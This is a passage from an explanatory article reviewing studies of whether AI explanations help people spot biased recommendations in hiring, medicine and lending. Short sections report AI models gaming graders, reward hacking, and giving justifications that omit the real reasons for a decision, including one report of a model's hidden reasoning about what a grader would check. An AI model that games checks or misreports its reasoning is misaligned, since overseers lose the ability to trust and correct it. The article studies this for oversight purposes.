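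If the same rates applied to 100 recommendations that a postcode had influenced, the short text would mention the postcode in about 29 and the reasoning in about 88. A recruiter who always opened the reasoning would learn of the postcode in roughly 59 more cases. In the other 12, neither layer would mention it.

How much the lower layer helps therefore depends on what the model wrote. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so opening it would not have revealed the bias. The prompts and automatic triggers described earlier would not have helped either, since they can only display reasons that the system has recorded.

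A summariser can add its own errors. Suppose the model's reasoning reads: "Good experience. The postcode worries me, but the referral makes up for it." A summary that reads "good experience and a referral" drops the one reason a recruiter ought to question. A summary that reads "good experience, but a long commute" replaces the postcode with a more acceptable concern that the model never wrote. The supplier can catch both errors by comparing the summary with the original reasoning, and so can the recruiter if the tool displays it. But if the model relied on the postcode and wrote only about experience, even an accurate summary will leave out the postcode.

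### Is written reasoning still worth reading?

Written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to look for reward hacking in the reasoning of another model that was writing software. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the actions and final output, and it worked even when the monitor was a weaker model.

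The type of task probably explains much of the difference between this result and the hiring experiments. A model finding a way around a set of software tests may need to work out the steps in writing, but Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model screening résumés can easily reach a decision and then produce a plausible justification. If they are right, written reasoning is least informative for the kind of recommendation where people most often worry about discrimination.

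Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint tests themselves. An explanation in ordinary language has to compress a very large calculation, so it always leaves something out. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but still correct about the reasons it gives.

They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and gave them other tests. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. This happened with more than 20 per cent of the chains in many settings, and with 60 per cent in one. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains that could be assessed this way counted as faithful.

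Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two had less than a 50 per cent chance. For hints hidden in formatting or in the question's metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions a hint in 13 per cent of its explanations, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. A recruiter normally reads only one explanation, which would omit the hint 87 per cent of the time. Still, the result suggests an easy check for suppliers, who could generate 16 explanations for each applicant in a sample and look for reasons that appear only occasionally.

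The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is fair when the question is whether written reasoning plays any part in a model's answers, but it matters less to someone looking for bias. An explanation that correctly describes the effect of experience but leaves out the effect of the postcode hides the bias, whichever term researchers use.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading the input and writing the output. akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* describes a tool Anthropic used to translate this activity into words. In one case from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the tool produced phrases about what an automatic grader was likely to check, but none of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

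Such a translation is also an explanation computed after the fact, and it may be wrong. Karvonen and Marks used a more direct test: they changed a model's internal activity and observed its decisions. They first compared the model's average activity for texts about people of different races, and did the same for gender. The differences gave them one direction for race and one for gender, each a pattern of activity that becomes stronger or weaker depending on the person described. While the model read a résumé, they then fixed its activity along each direction at the midpoint, so that it could no longer easily use race or gender in its decision.

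Neutralising these directions in four models reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below one. Since this changed the decisions, the directions must have had something to do with the bias. The method also helped to interpret a less obvious preference, for applicants who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges over those in alumni groups of mostly white ones. This could have reflected the colleges' location or prestige, but the preference shrank when the researchers neutralised the direction for race, which they had found using different texts.

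The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers had to choose race and gender in advance, so this method would not have found the preference for Spanish speakers unless someone had suspected it. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

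## Do people notice a biased model when they see its explanations?

Many rules about AI assume that a person who reviews a system's recommendations will catch the unfair ones. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination.

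According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions "interpretation tools" only as an example of what might help them, and it doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers with this support catch biased recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on suppliers and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause automation bias.

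The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The duty will apply to a résumé tool put on the market before December 2027 only if the supplier later changes its design significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

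US regulators have a similar hope. The Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### From a cue to a fair decision

An overseer who reads an explanation can fail to correct a bias in several ways. Take the applicant from the earlier example who scored 58 after losing five points for a postcode. To put this right, the recruiter has to do four things:

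1. *See the cue.* The recruiter opens the full layer and reads "postcode −5".
2. *Recognise it as bias.* The recruiter realises that a postcode says little about payroll work and may say a lot about ethnicity.
3. *Judge whether it affects this case.* Without the deduction, this applicant would score 63 and get an interview. Someone who scored 40 would reach only 45, so the recommendation would stay the same.
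4. *Correct the decision by the right amount.* Restoring one point leaves the applicant at 59, still below the cut-off. Ignoring the score altogether also throws away what the tool got right.

If recruiters succeed at each of the four steps 80 per cent of the times they reach it, they will correct only about 41 per cent of the biased decisions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so even fairly good overseers can leave most of them uncorrected.

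Researchers measure different parts of this process. Asking people whether a system is fair tests whether they recognise a bias. Comparing their decisions tests the combined result of all four steps, but doesn't show at which step people went wrong.

### Doctors and a model that looked at age

The largest medical test is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read up to nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, each with the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

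The first two cases had no AI and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from standard models and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. With these predictions, 226 of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

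Without AI, clinicians made the right judgement 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how the models changed this figure, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with an interval from 2.7 points less accurate to 7.2 points more accurate. The trial therefore doesn't show that heatmaps helped, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy clinicians lost to the biased predictions.

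Most of the loss without heatmaps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. In an example from the University of Michigan, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs.

Clinicians in the trial didn't have to click to see a heatmap, so the failure occurred with the cue already on the screen. But the researchers measured diagnoses, which can't show whether clinicians ignored the colours, misunderstood them, or understood them and still believed the prediction. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both what an explanation is and what it is communicating.

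It can be reasonable to believe a prediction even when the model's reasons are bad, because the patient may still have the disease, as in Fok and Weld's example of the mark outside the lung. But clinicians judging on their own were right 73 per cent of the time, so ignoring the biased models would have avoided most of the harm.

The trial had some limits. Clinicians took it as an online survey, and with a median age of 34, they were younger than the typical clinician. They each saw only three biased cases, too few to notice much of a pattern. Heatmaps are also harder to interpret than a list of named inputs.

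### Gender, or a college that stands in for it

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* describes an experiment that used such a list and measured both whether people noticed the bias and what they decided. The 350 participants, all in the United States, judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Most of the applicants' details came from a real lending website, but the researchers added gender or university.

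Each participant first saw ten applicants and a model's prediction for each. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. The women's rate was therefore two-thirds of the men's. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

Some participants saw profiles that gave each applicant's gender, which the model used directly. The others saw profiles that named a university instead, and the model marked down graduates of women's colleges. About three-fifths of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant.

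After the first ten applicants, participants rated the model's fairness to different genders on a five-point scale. The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths test. Some participants in the university version also saw which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

When the model used gender, the chart lowered the model's fairness rating by 0.89 points, so participants had evidently recognised the bias. But those who saw the chart also predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than those who didn't, which made their decisions less fair. When the model used universities, the chart did not significantly change the fairness rating, and participants who saw it again predicted on-time repayment for fewer women.

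| Change in acceptance rate, in percentage points | Women, gender version | Men, gender version | Women, university version | Men, university version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the chart | −13 | −4 | −7 | 0 |
| Chart users, after learning of the bias | +8 | +2 | +7 | 0 |
| Chart users, after also learning which colleges were associated with women | not tested | not tested | +10 | −3 |

All the changes for women in this table were statistically significant, and none of those for men were. Learning about the bias didn't significantly affect the decisions of people who hadn't seen the chart. In the university version, those who also learned about the colleges rated the model 0.42 points less fair but didn't make significantly fairer decisions.

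People who saw both the chart and the disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who saw neither. Chart users did become fairer once they knew about the bias, but the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm that the chart had caused.

The researchers suggest that explanations helped people justify the model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them, and some participants' written comments support this. Without a chart, people judged the universities by what they knew of them, but with one they tended to adopt the model's view, for example by writing that a graduate of a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after learning of the bias, one person thought that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

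The comments also show that people who noticed signs of bias didn't always correct for it. One participant believed that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory. Others knew about the bias but still rejected an applicant because the chart had more negatives than positives. If they had ignored the bar for gender or university, the positives would have outweighed the negatives.

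People who generally trusted AI more were also less likely to see the university model as unfair, which is another reason not to give them less detail.

Some features of the experiment may make the results look worse than they are. The researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreeing with the model, even though some participants who chose "neutral" had recognised the bias against a woman. The researchers had also assigned gender so that women in the data were late with repayments more often. Following the bias therefore made predictions slightly more accurate, which may seem a good reason to follow it if the task is to predict repayment. In every condition, participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's.

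Disclosure may also not explain all of the improvement. Everyone learned about the bias between the two rounds, so there was no comparison group that did the task twice without learning about it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from having just answered questions about fairness.

### More suspicion, but no better judgement

If a biased explanation leads people to overrule the model more often, the result depends on which recommendations they overrule. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl studied this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by keeping the recommendations the same and changing only the explanations.

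In one study, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person described was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The system was right about eight of the 14 people. Its six mistakes followed gender stereotypes: it classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

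One group saw only the recommendations. Another saw highlighting on job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third saw highlighting on pronouns, words such as "husband" and "wife", and words more common in one gender's biographies, such as "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models with different vocabularies. The researchers picked biographies for which both models gave the same answer, so every group received the same biased advice.

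People who saw job-related words rated the system's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for those who saw gendered words. The recommendations were identical, so the difference came from the words.

Participants who gave the system the lowest fairness rating overruled 52 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 31 per cent among those who gave it the highest. But those who thought it unfair overruled good recommendations more often as well as bad ones. Average accuracy was 59.5 per cent without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related words and 58.0 per cent with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57 per cent.

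Gendered highlighting still made the outcomes more equal. Without explanations, participants wrongly classed about 41 per cent of the women professors as teachers, compared with 22 per cent of the men. With gendered highlighting, this 19-point gap fell to about 10 points, because participants made the mistake less often with women and more often with men. Job-related highlighting widened the gap.

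The gap in error rates can shrink without people's judgement improving. Suppose people misclassify 40 of 100 women professors and 20 of 100 men professors. If growing suspicion of the system changes these numbers to 35 and 25, the gap halves from 20 to 10, but there are still 60 mistakes. Someone who cares most about equal error rates would call this progress, but five more men would miss out on a job because a recruiter's search lists them as teachers.

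In terms of the four steps, these participants saw the gendered words and recognised a bias, but could not judge which cases it had affected. A reader who sees "she" highlighted can tell that the model used gender, but not whether this particular woman is a professor, and many of the women the system called teachers were teachers. The experiment was deliberately difficult, with ambiguous biographies and many wrong recommendations, so people might do better where the evidence is clearer.

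Ratings of fairness are therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps people correct a bias. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* summarises an earlier study by Dodge and colleagues (2019), in which explanations that showed similar cases helped people notice differences in how fairly the system treated individuals. People who saw explanations of how each input influenced decisions were more confident that they understood the system and saw it as fairer. Because the study examined how people judge fairness, it does not show whether the explanations would have helped them make fairer decisions.

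### Taking on the machine's bias

Knowing how people respond to biased advice without explanations helps show whether explanations make matters better or worse. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people who screened résumés for 16 occupations. Candidates' names and affinity group memberships indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants saw recommendations from simulated AI models, some of which had racial preferences based on estimates of bias in real systems.

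According to HR Dive, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they worked without AI or with a neutral model. When the model was moderately biased, their choices matched its bias, whether it favoured white or non-white candidates. They followed a severely biased model's picks about 90 per cent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

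Human review offers little protection against a severely biased tool. Suppose 100 jobs each have one white and one non-white applicant who are equally good. Without AI, non-white applicants would get about 50 of the jobs. If the tool always recommends the white applicant and recruiters follow it in 90 cases, non-white applicants get 10. Review therefore prevents only about a fifth of the loss that following the tool every time would cause.

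The University of Washington interprets the remaining 10 per cent as a sign that people may recognise severe bias without being able to resist it fully. The choices alone can't confirm this, since people may have rejected some of the model's picks for other reasons. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers conclude that people could not adequately identify or reduce the bias, and that rules requiring a human in the loop are insufficient. Human review is common in practice. In survey data cited in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without it.

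This experiment used a laboratory task with AI-written résumés, so experienced recruiters might resist biased advice more. It also doesn't show whether an explanation would have made the bias easier to see. But it does show that the bias in participants' choices came from the advice, because similar participants chose evenly without it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment with a biased scoring algorithm supports the same conclusion.

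People may also keep a bias after they stop seeing the AI's output. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* describes a study by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) of decisions about rental housing. Explanations led participants to make more unfair decisions, even when they could no longer see the model's predictions or explanations. One plausible reason is that people can learn a reusable rule from an explanation. If the AI recommends rejecting an applicant who "attended a weak college" and gives that as the reason, the user can apply it to the next applicant, which they couldn't do with the recommendation alone.

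An employer that stops using a biased résumé tool might therefore keep some of its bias. If recruiters have come to see career gaps as a warning sign, they may keep rejecting applicants who have them. A later tool trained on those decisions could also penalize career gaps, even if it came from a different supplier.

### What adjustable detail could change

None of these experiments let users adjust the level of detail. In the three main experiments with explanations, the heatmap, chart or highlighting was either on the screen or absent. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of how often people would have opened a layer that revealed a bias, but they do show that people can make mistakes even when that information is on the screen.

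A layered explanation could make bias harder to notice if its top layer gives only reasons that seem legitimate. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants rated identical advice one point fairer when they saw job-related words. A recruiter who reads "strong payroll experience" might be similarly reassured and have less reason to open the layer that lists the postcode.

Deeper layers make a decision easier to correct if they contain numbers. A recruiter who reads "postcode −5" can add five points back, but a clinician can't subtract the effect of a patient's bones from a heatmap. People won't always do this sum, since participants rejected loan applicants despite knowing about the bias. A tool could do it for them and display the score with and without the suspect input.

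But someone still has to tell the recruiter that a postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, as the researchers did when they told participants which colleges were associated with women. An employer may need data on ethnicity to establish that link. The regulation that postponed the oversight duty also lets organisations process such data in more circumstances to detect and correct bias, and this extension covers employers that use high-risk systems. They may do so only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary, and under safeguards.

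When people get this information also matters. In the loan experiment, participants learned about the colleges before the second round, and some then struggled to remember which ones admitted both men and women. A recruiter who learns about postcodes in a training session may have the same trouble when reviewing applications later. With a note beside the deduction, the recruiter would not have to remember.

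## Which kinds of explanation are better at exposing bias?

A note beside a postcode deduction can warn a recruiter only about a bias that somebody has already found. The heatmaps, charts and highlighted words in the last section were poor at revealing unknown biases, partly because each explained a single case, and most learned biases are visible only across many cases. Some researchers have therefore tried explanations that describe the data a system learned from or show how it treats different groups.

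### Describing the training data

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) wrote explanations of the training data for four AI systems. Each had five sections, covering how the data was collected, whom it described, what it was suitable for, its known problems and general facts about it. Readers chose which sections to open.

The 27 participants looked at all four systems. One recommended bail decisions and another recognised facial expressions. The explanations for these two contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples, uneven numbers of people from different groups and past problems with the data. The other two systems, one that assessed university applications and one that identified people by their speech, had fairly balanced data.

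Participants rated the systems with flawed data as less fair (a median of 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28, compared with 22.5) and trusted them less. Twelve of the 27 said the charts showing who was in the data gave them a clear picture of possible biases. One worked out that a model trained mostly on applicants from Canada would probably favour Canadians.

These results are encouraging, but nobody rated a system without seeing an explanation, and the bail system always came with flawed data. Someone who dislikes the idea of software influencing bail might have given it a low rating anyway. Five participants also said they trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed.

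People do much worse when they have to find the pattern in the data themselves. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments in which 769 people assessed a prototype system that recognises facial expressions. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, participants in one experiment saw training images in which the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In another, every face was white. Most participants noticed no bias in either set of images.

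Participants were much more likely to notice when the system performed badly, for example by misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly. Black participants were more likely than white participants to spot the problem in the data, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. One of the researchers was surprised that people missed such an obvious pattern.

The two sets of results are compatible. Anik and Bunt asked people to read charts and written notes that pointed out what was wrong with the data, whereas participants in the later experiments looked at photographs and had to infer both the pattern and its consequences. A training-data explanation for a résumé tool should therefore tell recruiters the consequence, for example "The tool has seen few people with career gaps succeed in this job, so it may underrate them", instead of leaving them to deduce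 it from a table.

The consequence is harder to state if the counts look fine. Suppose the tool learned from 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and past recruiters interviewed 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, who were equally qualified. A chart of the applicants would show equal numbers of men and women but leave out the recruiters' decisions, which are the source of the problem.

Such a chart might even do harm. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it were associated with more trust in the system and higher expectations of fairness. That response is reasonable if the system's problem was a lack of diversity, but it could make people less suspicious of a balanced dataset full of unfair labels.

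People can also misread a chart. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, participants saw a card showing how often each outcome occurred in the training data. Some misunderstood it even after the researchers explained it, and some who understood it took the size of the dataset as a sign of accuracy.

The employer may also have little information to put in the explanation. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) gives examples of AI suppliers' answers to public bodies that asked about training data, scored from 1 (no information) to 3 (specific information). One supplier of object-detection software wrote that it had collected and used its datasets legally, "exceeding industry best-practice standards", but scored 1 because it hadn't described any of them. A chatbot supplier scored 2 for naming the general source of its data, its customers' public websites. If an explanation were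 built on the first answer, a recruiter who opened its most detailed level would find no description of the training data.

### More detail about the data

Anik and Bunt returned to the subject in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), a study of how much detail to give. The 32 participants saw either a summary or a detailed explanation of a system's training data, presented either all at once or through progressive disclosure, in which users open further detail when they want it.

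People who got more detail felt they understood the system better, trusted it more and considered it fairer. They preferred the detailed version even though it took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that effort, although it made people feel they had learned more.

A project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports that progressive disclosure kept effort close to that of a summary and that people preferred summaries. The published abstract contradicts both claims and is the better source. The detailed explanations took moderate effort in any case, rated 3.5 out of 7 in a follow-up paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026).

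A useful explanation should lower people's fairness ratings of an unfair system and raise their ratings of a fair one, as the 2021 explanations seemed to do. If more detail raises ratings whether or not the system is fair, it may be reassuring people instead of informing them.

Besides collecting ratings, the researchers asked participants to list the system's advantages and disadvantages and checked whether these critiques were accurate. This is sensible because naming a specific flaw, such as "it has hardly any data on older applicants", shows that a person has learned something, while ticking "I understand the system" may not. But Anik and Bunt acknowledge that this measure is limited, because participants drew different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions that mattered.

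They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, possibly looking for support for their first impressions. The summaries sometimes left people uncertain. Anik and Bunt see this uncertainty as a risk because too little information makes it hard to reason about a system. But for someone checking a hiring tool, some doubt may be better than unjustified confidence.

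In an earlier study by Anik and Bunt, 39 people critiqued an automated hiring system after reading an explanation of its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The study found that the format affected both what people criticised and how accurate they were. Another project page, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, reports that the question-and-answer group made more precise criticisms but looked only into problems they already suspected. The other page's discrepancies are a reason for caution, but one would expect this pattern when people choose their own layers.

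Anik and Bunt now suggest labelling such explanations with their limits. A label could state that the explanation helps people assess what the data cover, but not whether an individual prediction is correct or fair. A recruiter would need that warning because a description of the training data can't show how many points an applicant lost.

### Measuring a gap and finding its source

The facial-expression experiments suggest showing people biased results instead of biased data. This is easy with faces, because anyone can see when the system mistakes a smile for a frown. Recruiters rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done, so they can't see such mistakes. Somebody has to collect the results for them and compare the groups.

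Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, propose a display that shows both the size of the gap between two groups and how much each input contributes to it. To calculate an input's share:

1. Measure the gap between the groups.
2. Shuffle the input, so that each person gets somebody else's value at random.
3. Run the model again and measure the new gap.
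4. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the new gaps and subtract the average from the original gap.

In symbols, with *S* for the original gap and *S*₁ to *S*ₖ for the gaps after *k* shuffles:

*share* = *S* − (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₖ) / *k*

Suppose the résumé tool recommends interviews for 80 per cent of qualified applicants from group A and 60 per cent from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. An analyst shuffles the postcodes among the applications, so that each still has a postcode but it no longer carries information about the applicant. If the gap now averages 5 points, the postcode accounts for 15 points of the original gap.

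This display has an advantage over the breakdown of a single score. A recruiter who reads "postcode −5" has to know that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity to notice possible bias. In the display, the postcode would have a long bar even if nobody had suspected it.

But the shares don't always add up to the gap between the groups. Suppose the tool rejects only those qualified applicants who have both a certain postcode and a career gap. In group B, 20 per cent of the qualified applicants have both, and nobody else has either. If the groups are the same size, shuffling the postcodes leaves only about 2 per cent of group B with both. The gap between the groups falls from 0.20 to 0.02, so the postcode's share is 0.18. Shuffling the career gaps gives the same result, so the two shares add up to 0.36, nearly twice the original gap.

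Somebody also has to choose which gap to measure. The example compares how often the tool accepts qualified people in each group. The display by Daish and colleagues compares how often the people a model predicts will reoffend actually do so in each group. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### The parole experiment

Daish and colleagues tested the display, but not the calculation behind it, on 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to offenders. The cases came from real Florida criminal records, which the researchers had altered so that criminal history no longer correlated with race or sex.

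Every participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a fairness display. On the display, a dashed line showed the AI's overall bias for or against an ethnic group, and bars showed each input's contribution.

For each participant, the researchers calculated how often decisions were correct for Black candidates and for white candidates, and treated the difference as a sign of bias. The average difference was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the display. The difference between men and women shrank in much the same way. Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations made decisions significantly fairer.

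The experiment could not show whether the display helps people catch a biased model, because it did not use one. The researchers simulated the advice so that it was right equally often for every group. They generated the displays with random numbers, so that half showed low bias and half showed high bias. A participant who saw a large bias against Black candidates and granted more of them parole to compensate would have been correcting a bias that did not exist.

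A more basic problem is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the display, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions.

A participant who makes eight decisions judges four Black and four white candidates. An unbiased participant might get three of the white candidates right and two of the Black candidates, a gap of 25 percentage points. With 16 candidates in each group, one extra mistake changes the gap by only about 6 points.

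Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time in every condition. For an unbiased person with that accuracy who judges *n* candidates from each group, the standard deviation of the gap is:

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions couldn't cancel out. On a bell curve, the average size of a gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. For *n* = 4, this gives 0.8 × √0.12, or about 28 percentage points.

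| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Candidates from each group (*n*) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average gap expected from chance alone | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| Gap found between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap found between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

An exact calculation, without the bell curve, gives 27, 19 and 14. So chance could account for gaps as large as those in the study, and for nearly all of the decline. It would also explain why the gap between men and women shrank as much as the gap between Black and white candidates, even though the displays were only about ethnic bias.

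All six gaps in the study are slightly smaller than even the exact figures. That isn't suspicious, because participants saw equal numbers of reoffenders and non-reoffenders from each group. If one of these two types of people was easier to judge, gaps due to chance would be somewhat smaller than the formula predicts.

Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues ran a simulation with synthetic data to check whether the unequal numbers of decisions would affect the results, and found no significant effect. But they don't report the gaps the simulation produced, and their finding is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which going from 8 decisions to 32 halves the expected gap.

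The gaps in the study fell by slightly more than half (58 per cent for race and 55 per cent for sex), so the display may have had a small effect. The researchers could check this without new participants by drawing a balanced set of eight decisions at random from each person's 32 and recalculating the gaps. If the display works, the gaps should still be clearly smaller than when people decided alone.

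The study's other main result raises a similar question. Participants' decisions to deny parole were correct 45 per cent of the time on average when they worked alone, and 63 per cent with the display. But half of the candidates went on to reoffend, so a group that gets 60 per cent of its decisions right must be right about more than half of the people it turns down. The 45 per cent average could arise if the researchers gave a zero to participants who denied nobody parole, which is more likely when each person makes only eight decisions.

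The display was also hard to use. Despite watching an introductory video, participants identified the amount of bias correctly only 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent of the time. They rated the version with the display the least usable of the three (65 out of 100, compared with 76 for working alone). Showing users the gaps between groups could plausibly still lead to fairer decisions, but this experiment provides almost no evidence that it does.

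### Other ways to compare people

Designers have several alternatives to a chart of gaps between groups. All of them require some work before the user sees a case and some at the time of the decision.

| Design | Work for the supplier or an auditor beforehand | Work for the user with each case |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the protected trait | Record the trait and run the model again with another value | Decide whether a changed result is unfair |
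| Show matched cases from two groups | Decide what makes two people comparable, and find pairs | Spot the difference and ask whether anything justifies it |
| Let users query subgroups | Collect results along with group membership | Think of the right group and judge whether a gap is due to chance |
| Warn of a known bias | Find the bias, measure it and identify its proxies | Work out whether it affected this case, and correct for it |

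In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed four kinds of explanation to more than 160 online workers. The explanations were for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using data from Florida with a known racial bias. One kind told people whether changing a defendant's race would change the prediction. Race is a protected trait, which means the law usually doesn't allow it to influence a decision. Another kind described similar past cases, and the remaining two described how the model worked as a whole.

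The results suggest that no single kind of explanation is best for every bias. According to Anik and Bunt's summary of the study, similar cases helped people notice uneven treatment of individuals, while explanations of the whole model could help them identify a bias that ran through it.

A sentence like "changing this person's race changes the prediction" is hard to misunderstand and leaves the user little to work out. But it rarely appears, because Dodge and colleagues found only 23 defendants in the dataset for whom it was true, all very close to the model's cut-off. For every other defendant, users would have read that race made no difference to the prediction, even if it had changed the defendant's score. A designer could avoid this by also reporting the change in the score.

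Proxies are a more serious difficulty. If a tool never uses ethnicity but marks people down for their postcodes, the explanation will correctly show that changing an applicant's ethnicity has no effect. A recruiter could easily take that as proof that the tool is fair. To reveal the bias, someone would have to know that the postcode mattered and change it as well.

Matched cases can reveal a proxy if the designer doesn't match people on the proxy itself. Suppose a woman with a career gap scores 58 on the first version of the résumé tool. The tool shows her next to a man with the same experience, skills and certificate but no gap, who scores 67. The recruiter can see that she missed an interview because of the gap, and may question whether the gap should matter. If the software also matches people on career gaps, it will show her next to a man with a gap who also scores 58, and the comparison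 will look fair.

Somebody must therefore decide in advance which differences between people are legitimate, which is most of what the recruiter needed help deciding. There is little evidence on how matched pairs affect decisions, but one participant in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* overruled a prediction that a woman would repay her loan late after noticing that the model had approved a man with the same occupation. That participant found the pair unaided, but a tool could present such pairs routinely.

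Anik and Bunt propose letting users compare groups or inspect parts of the data themselves, but they haven't tested it. To find a bias this way, users must think of the group to check and have enough cases from it. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and ten areas make 400 combinations. With 4,000 past applications, each combination would contain ten people on average. If a user tested all 400 at the usual 5 per cent level, a fair tool would still produce about 20 apparent biases. An auditor with a statistical plan can deal with this, but a recruiter checking subgroups between interviews probably can't.

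### Warning people about a known bias

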